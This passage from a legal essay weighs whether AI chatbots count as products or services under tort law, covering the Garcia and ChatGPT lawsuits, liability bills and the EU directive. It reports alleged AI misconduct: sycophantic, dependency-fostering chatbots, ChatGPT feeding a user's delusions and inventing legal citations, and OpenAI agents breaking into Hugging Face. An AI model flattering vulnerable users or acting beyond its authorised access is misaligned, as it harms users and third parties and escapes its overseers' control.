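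Conway drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida state judge treated a ride-hailing app as a product because the claim concerned the app's design and not any information in it. The distinction is easier to apply to a ride-hailing app than to a chatbot, whose main function is to produce language. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". But the judge in the Netflix case could similarly say that there would have been no claim without the content. Both statements would be true of Garcia's case, so neither is enough to separate design from expression.

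The distinction works best for features separate from the text, such as age checks, parental controls or a system that stops a conversation when a user mentions suicide. It is harder to apply to a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever a user says. A developer might describe that tendency as expression, while a plaintiff would call it a design choice made during training. The developer's own system produces a chatbot's text, whereas other users write most of the harmful material on social media. This makes the plaintiff's description more plausible, but the distinction is still hard to apply.

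The ruling was also provisional. Like the judges in *Perlmutter*, Conway ruled on the complaint alone, and she did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. In July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal the question immediately. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the case ended without a trial or an appeals court's review of her reasoning.

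### The ChatGPT cases in California

OpenAI now faces similar claims over ChatGPT. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve California cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) paused all twelve, including further challenges to the complaints, until a judge took charge of them. OpenAI supported coordination, but two sets of plaintiffs opposed it, including the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life.

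The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT's design fostered psychological dependency. They point to its humanlike mannerisms, flattery that affirms users' emotions, constant prompting to continue the conversation, and a memory that stores intimate details. This follows the approach that succeeded in the social media litigation, since a court could examine each feature separately.

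*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the Raine family's argument that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. In California, showing this is one of two ways to prove a design defect. The other is to weigh the design's benefits against its risks, taking into account whether a safer alternative was feasible. The choice of test could matter a great deal. National Law Review points out that a developer cannot trace a particular output to a specific line of programming, so it may be hard to show which alternative design would have prevented it.

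In its filings, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service". The title of the coordinated cases only identifies the proceeding, though McWaters and Stubblefield treat it as further evidence that courts are accepting product liability for AI. The February order decided how the cases should be managed and did not address whether ChatGPT is a product.

A federal ruling in April 2026 was similarly limited. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg is suing OpenAI for strict liability and negligence, claiming that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case because of a related one in state court. According to Courthouse News, Judge Richard Seeborg refused and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. He decided only that the federal case could continue alongside the state one.

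Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that four more people sued OpenAI in San Francisco on October 14, and that the legal organization behind those suits expects them to join the coordinated cases. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits the same day, as Florida had in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A company can mislead customers about a service as easily as about a product, so that allegation depends much less on the classification.

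### The Florida State University shooting

Other suits concern people harmed by a ChatGPT user. In April 2025 a gunman carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University. One widow says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack that killed her husband.

In September 2026 OpenAI argued that the federal court in Florida should dismiss these claims because the company could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The widow has replied that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI, Law360 reports.

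*Grindr* and *Garcia* both favor the plaintiffs on whether software can be a product, but neither binds the judge hearing these cases. *Garcia* may also help OpenAI. If the gunman used ChatGPT mainly to obtain facts, the company can argue that the claims concern ideas and information, which Conway excluded. The plaintiffs would do better to identify a missing safeguard, such as a system for recognizing when a user is planning violence.

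No court is known to have decided, as of early December 2026, whether ChatGPT is a product.

### Bills that would settle the label

Several American bills would remove the question from the courts, much as the blood shield laws did, but with the opposite result.

The broadest is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) defines an AI system as a "covered product" and would let injured people sue its developer in federal court on four grounds:

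- failing to take reasonable care over the design;
- failing to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
- breaking an express warranty;
- supplying a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

The fourth ground is strict liability, on much the same terms as section 402A. For the first ground, careless design, the bill includes the usual requirement that the plaintiff prove a reasonable alternative design, but it does not repeat this requirement for strict liability. Courts would have to decide whether a plaintiff could avoid the requirement by relying on the fourth ground instead.

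The bill also distinguishes developers from deployers, the businesses that use an AI system to serve others. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Neither developers nor deployers could use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

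An Illinois bill, HB 5044, is shorter and in one respect harsher. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), introduced in February, chatbots "are deemed products" for strict liability. A provider would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, however careful the provider had been. The provision does not mention a defect, so read literally it would go beyond ordinary product liability, which requires one. The bill would also apply to anyone who makes a chatbot available, which could include a shop or clinic using another company's system.

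The Illinois bill covers only injuries to users, so the families of people shot by a ChatGPT user could not rely on it. Like the federal bill, it will lapse in January 2027, when the state's legislative term ends, unless it becomes law first.

New Jersey legislators introduced a more recent bill, A5607, on October 5, 2026. An Assembly committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, but it still needed votes in both chambers. According to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, the bill would expressly allow product liability claims over chatbots and would set rules on their content and use of data. EPIC, a privacy organization, helped write the model bill on which supporters say A5607 is based.

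### The European directive

The European Union has gone further than any of these proposals by adopting a law. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive behind the British and Danish cases on infected blood and a damaged kidney. The new directive defines software, including AI, as a product, and Segura and Lanphear note that this holds even when a company delivers the software as a service. The directive therefore covers a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, and OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software-based service" would not exempt it.

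The new rules are due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write them into national law. They cover medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury, which matters for claims about chatbots. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

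## Does the reasoning about blood apply to AI?

No court filing or scholarly article appears to have applied *Perlmutter* or a blood shield law to AI, so any comparison has to rest on the opinion and the statutes. Judge Fuld's opinion gives three reasons that can be tested against AI: the patient's main purpose was treatment, nobody could detect the virus, and the law should not hold a careful institution liable for trying to heal.

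### What the customer bargained for

AI often reaches people through a hospital, a law firm or another business, so Fuld's test can give different results for that business and the developer.

A hospital might run a patient's scan through a diagnostic model that misses a tumor. The patient came for treatment and may not know that the model exists. On Fuld's reasoning, the model is one of the materials of medicine, like iodine or bandages, and the hospital has provided a service. The developer, however, has only licensed software to the hospital and takes no part in the patient's care. Its position is like that of the blood bank in *Russell*, a Florida case that let a patient sue the bank as a seller.

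A New York court might be more protective. In *Krom v. Sharp & Dohme, Inc.* (1958), the New York Appellate Division drew on *Perlmutter* in a suit over blood plasma even though the hospital was not a party. The judge in *Jennings v. Roosevelt Hospital* later protected three blood banks, but he relied partly on the state's blood statute, and no similar statute is known to cover diagnostic software.

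Patients harmed by medical software have sued the developer, the hospital or both, according to Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024). In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective interface led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not.

In *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, Evans and Pasquale explain that federal regulation gives patients a further argument against developers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, not medical practice. Under a 2016 statute, it can regulate software that analyzes medical images. It can also regulate software that recommends treatment if the developer does not intend doctors to be able to review the reasons for a recommendation. If doctors can review the reasons, the statute treats the use of the software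 as medical practice. Evans and Pasquale expect state courts to accept that whatever the FDA regulates is a product. A legislature can override that classification for liability purposes, as the Illinois blood shield law does, but without such a statute for software, the FDA's classification should carry more weight.

The classification matters to patients because negligence claims over medical software often fail to hold the developer liable. Evans and Pasquale note that developers commonly use license terms to shift liability to hospitals, but those terms cannot waive the rights of a patient who never signed them. A patient may also struggle to show that anyone was careless. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare’s Black-Box AI Era* (2024) warns that it can be impossible to understand how an opaque system reached its result. If the standard of care is what a doctor would notice unaided,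 a model that is more accurate than doctors on average may meet that standard even if it is regularly wrong about patients from groups missing from its training data.

A consumer who pays for a chatbot is in a different position, because they bargained for access to the system itself. The developer supplies it directly, with no doctor or lawyer as intermediary, much as a restaurant supplies food. Fuld's opinion is therefore of little help to the developer. The developer can reply that customers really want advice, company or finished work, which are services when people provide them.

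That reply carries a risk, because a developer that convinces a court its AI is a service might then have to meet a professional's standard of care. In March 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practiced law without a license by helping someone conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* presents this case, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, as one that treats the company as a service provider with professional responsibilities.

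In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposes asking whether a company mass-markets its software or makes it for a particular customer. This test does not depend on how broadly a judge describes the customer's purpose. She points out that courts exempted services to protect professionals such as doctors and architects, whose work depends on individual judgment. ChatGPT's conversations differ, but its code is the same for everyone, so she considers it closer to a product.

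A recent New York ruling applied something like Fuld's test to software that customers use over the internet. Companies use Beeline's online system to request temporary workers, choose among candidates and handle billing. The state taxed Beeline's fees as sales of prewritten software. Beeline replied that it sold a matching service and that the software was only the means of providing it. In January 2026, five judges of the New York Appellate Division upheld the tax in *Matter of Beeline.com, Inc. v State of New York Tax Appeals Tribunal*. The state's tax tribunal had found that the software was central to the services rather than incidental, much as Fuld had asked whether blood was incidental. Some clients could claim a credit or end their contracts if the software's core functions became unavailable. Beeline also adapted forms and documents for each client, but this did not make the software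 custom-made because the code stayed the same.

A chatbot subscription fits this reasoning even better, since a customer who loses access to the system has almost nothing left. But *Beeline* is a tax case. New York's tax statute counts prewritten software as tangible personal property, however the seller delivers it, and presumes that the receipts are taxable. The judges also had to uphold any rational decision by the tribunal, even if they could reasonably have reached a different one. None of this applies to a personal injury claim. The ruling still usefully illustrates the reasoning, and Fuld himself borrowed from a tax case about eyeglasses.

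Clients hire a law firm for its lawyers' judgment and advocacy. An AI agent that helps with research or drafting is secondary to that, as blood was to Gussie Perlmutter's treatment, so the firm is like the hospital and the developer of a general-purpose agent is like the blood bank. Sharkey thinks an agent trained on one firm's past work to imitate its style and expertise may be closer to a service.

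Whether AI is a product or a service may make little difference to the client, though. Product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, whereas bad legal work usually causes a client to lose money or a case. The client would normally sue the firm for malpractice, which is a form of negligence. The firm also has a weaker excuse than Beth David Hospital had, because a lawyer can look up the cases an AI system cites. Pearson (2026), in *Whodunit?*, recalls Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz told a court considering sanctions that he had assumed ChatGPT was a search engine.

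The comparison with blood weakens as agents do more of the work. Blood supplied none of the hospital's skill, but an agent that researches the law and writes the brief does part of what the client hired the lawyers to do. That could be a reason to treat its developer as a service provider too, although some courts have defined a service as work done by people. Sharkey quotes a California court that called a service "no more than direct human action or human performance".

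### A danger that nobody can predict

The closest AI equivalent of the undetectable virus appears in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026), by the technology trade association NetChoice. The bill would class chatbots as products. NetChoice argues that AI systems keep changing through updates and retraining, that the same output can help one person and harm another, and that nobody can predict every failure before release. It contrasts AI systems with brake pads and drugs, which it says cause harm in foreseeable ways. Google made a similar argument about chatbots' changing outputs in May 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss a father's claims over his son's suicide, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

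But a developer that cannot predict a particular bad answer may still be able to find out how often such answers occur. It can test two versions of a model on the same conversations, compare their responses to users who mention suicide, and measure whether a new safeguard helps. A design claim depends on whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, and it does not require anyone to have foreseen the exact conversation that caused the harm.

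Drugs are also a poor example for NetChoice. Sharkey points out that even after clinical trials, much remains uncertain about how a drug will affect a larger and more varied population. The law therefore requires manufacturers to keep monitoring the drug and to update its warnings. She would expect AI developers to do the same after they test and release a model.

NetChoice's argument about the Illinois bill itself is stronger, because the bill might make a developer liable even after the developer showed that no better design or safeguard was available.

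Other writers start from the same premise and reach the opposite conclusion. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate, and that the law should therefore treat it as ultrahazardous. This legal category covers activities such as blasting with explosives, where those responsible pay for the harm even if they took every care. The article followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot stop AI agents from harming third parties. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, favors strict liability because it would move the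 risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

The disagreement with Fuld is partly about who bears the risk. Fuld reasoned that healing involves balancing risks to the patient, and the patient in Perlmutter had accepted a transfusion and stood to benefit from it. His argument is much weaker when the injured party is a stranger, such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to OpenAI's experiment and gained nothing from it.

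### Protecting a valuable activity

NetChoice also warns that strict liability would deter companies from developing AI applications, which would hurt the people who would have used them. NetChoice would rely on existing negligence and fraud law instead. Legislators had a similar fear about blood, but patients needed blood to survive and had no substitute. A model that reads scans in a clinic with no radiologist might be almost as necessary, but a companion chatbot is not. An argument based on necessity would therefore justify protecting particular uses of AI rather than the whole industry.

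Sharkey argues that liability makes products safer. If developers must pay for harm they could have prevented at a reasonable cost, they have a reason to test their systems and add safeguards before release. Lawsuits also uncover information about risks, which regulators can use to write better rules. She would combine product liability with safety review before release, as American law already does for drugs.

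Neither NetChoice nor Sharkey measures the effect of liability on AI. NetChoice does not name any application that a company abandoned, and Sharkey relies on economic theory and the history of cars, mass-produced goods and drugs. Pearson doubts that stricter liability would drastically slow development, because competition and the prospect of huge profits would keep companies developing AI. Evans and Pasquale accept that stricter liability might delay the spread of medical software, but think a delay could be justified if the software injures people or entrenches unequal access to good care. The effects of the blood shield laws are also unclear, so experience with blood cannot settle the argument.

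### Why the label may matter less for AI

Infected blood has a manufacturing defect, so whether a patient had to prove negligence depended on whether the court classed blood as a product or a service. Most suits over AI instead allege bad design or missing warnings. Sharkey reports that most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, and a warning by whether it was reasonable. So a plaintiff who persuades a court that a chatbot is a product may still have to prove something close to negligence.

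Negligence and product liability claims can look similar. In the K.G.M. verdict against Meta and YouTube, the jury decided only whether the companies were negligent, yet the law firm Epstein Becker Green describes the jury as having applied "product liability logic" to the design of algorithms.

The label matters more in states that use a consumer-expectations test, such as California, where the Raine family relies on it, and Florida, whose Supreme Court reaffirmed it in 2015. *Garcia*, the Florida State University cases and the coordinated ChatGPT cases all arose in these two states. A plaintiff who uses the test may not have to identify a better design. But Evans and Pasquale expect courts to reject it for clinical software, because jurors could not understand the risks without expert witnesses. Jurors would find it easier to say how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager.

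Some AI failures might still qualify as manufacturing defects. Evans and Pasquale imagine a developer that avoids FDA regulation by saying that doctors will be able to review its software's reasoning. If a doctor then cannot explain the software's recommendation to a jury, the patient could argue that the software departed from its intended design. However, a court might answer that every copy matches the design and that the defect is in the design.

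A single harmful answer from a chatbot that usually answers well also resembles one infected unit of blood among many sound ones. A developer may know that a certain share of answers will be bad, which is similar to one of the Third Restatement's reasons for strict liability for flawed units. But a plaintiff would have difficulty showing what the harmful answer departed from, because a chatbot has no blueprint for each answer.

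### Proposals to limit AI liability

Blood shield laws generally leave negligence claims alone, but three proposals on AI would restrict them.

Illinois SB 3444 would protect the developers of the most expensive AI models. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and Cutinello called it an initiative of OpenAI in a Daily Line report on a hearing. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm must involve death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be criminal if a person did it.

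To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

SB 3444 covers far fewer injuries than a blood shield but bars more kinds of claims. The family of one person harmed by a chatbot could still sue on any ground, while the survivors of a catastrophe would have to prove at least recklessness. The bill attaches conditions that a typical blood shield lacks, but it lets developers choose their own risk thresholds and does not say how safe a model must be. A supporter quoted by Quartz (2026) says the approach focuses on reducing the risk of serious harm. The Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois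 General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors their systems make when doctors, lawyers or other professionals use them to serve clients. A developer would have to publish technical documentation, including the system's known limitations, and the protection would not cover recklessness or fraud. The professional would still have to use the system carefully. In the hospital and law firm examples, the bill would give the developer the protection that the court in *Russell* denied the blood bank, and would leave the hospital or firm liable for negligence.

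Pearson, then a law student at Arizona State University, would protect the users of AI instead. If an AI system committed a tort or crime under a user's supervision, the user would be liable only for recklessness, which Pearson defines as recognizing the possibility of the harm and ignoring it. An injured person could overcome this shield by proving any of three things:

- the user had technical expertise in AI;
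- the same system had previously done something similar under the user's supervision;
- the user had deliberately chosen a system that was obviously designed to be dangerous.

Liability for negligent use would pass to the developer or, if a different company marketed the system, to that company. Pearson reasons that these companies can prevent accidents most cheaply. They would not be liable for deliberate or reckless misuse.

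A weakness of Pearson's proposal is that a company could defeat the shield by making new users complete a tutorial about the system's dangers, so a developer could return liability to its customers with a little training. The proposal also makes no exception for professionals, so a doctor or lawyer without technical knowledge of AI might escape liability for careless use. If a legislature combined this rule with the RISE Act's protection for developers, an injured patient or client might be unable to recover from anyone without proving recklessness, a result that blood shield laws generally avoid.
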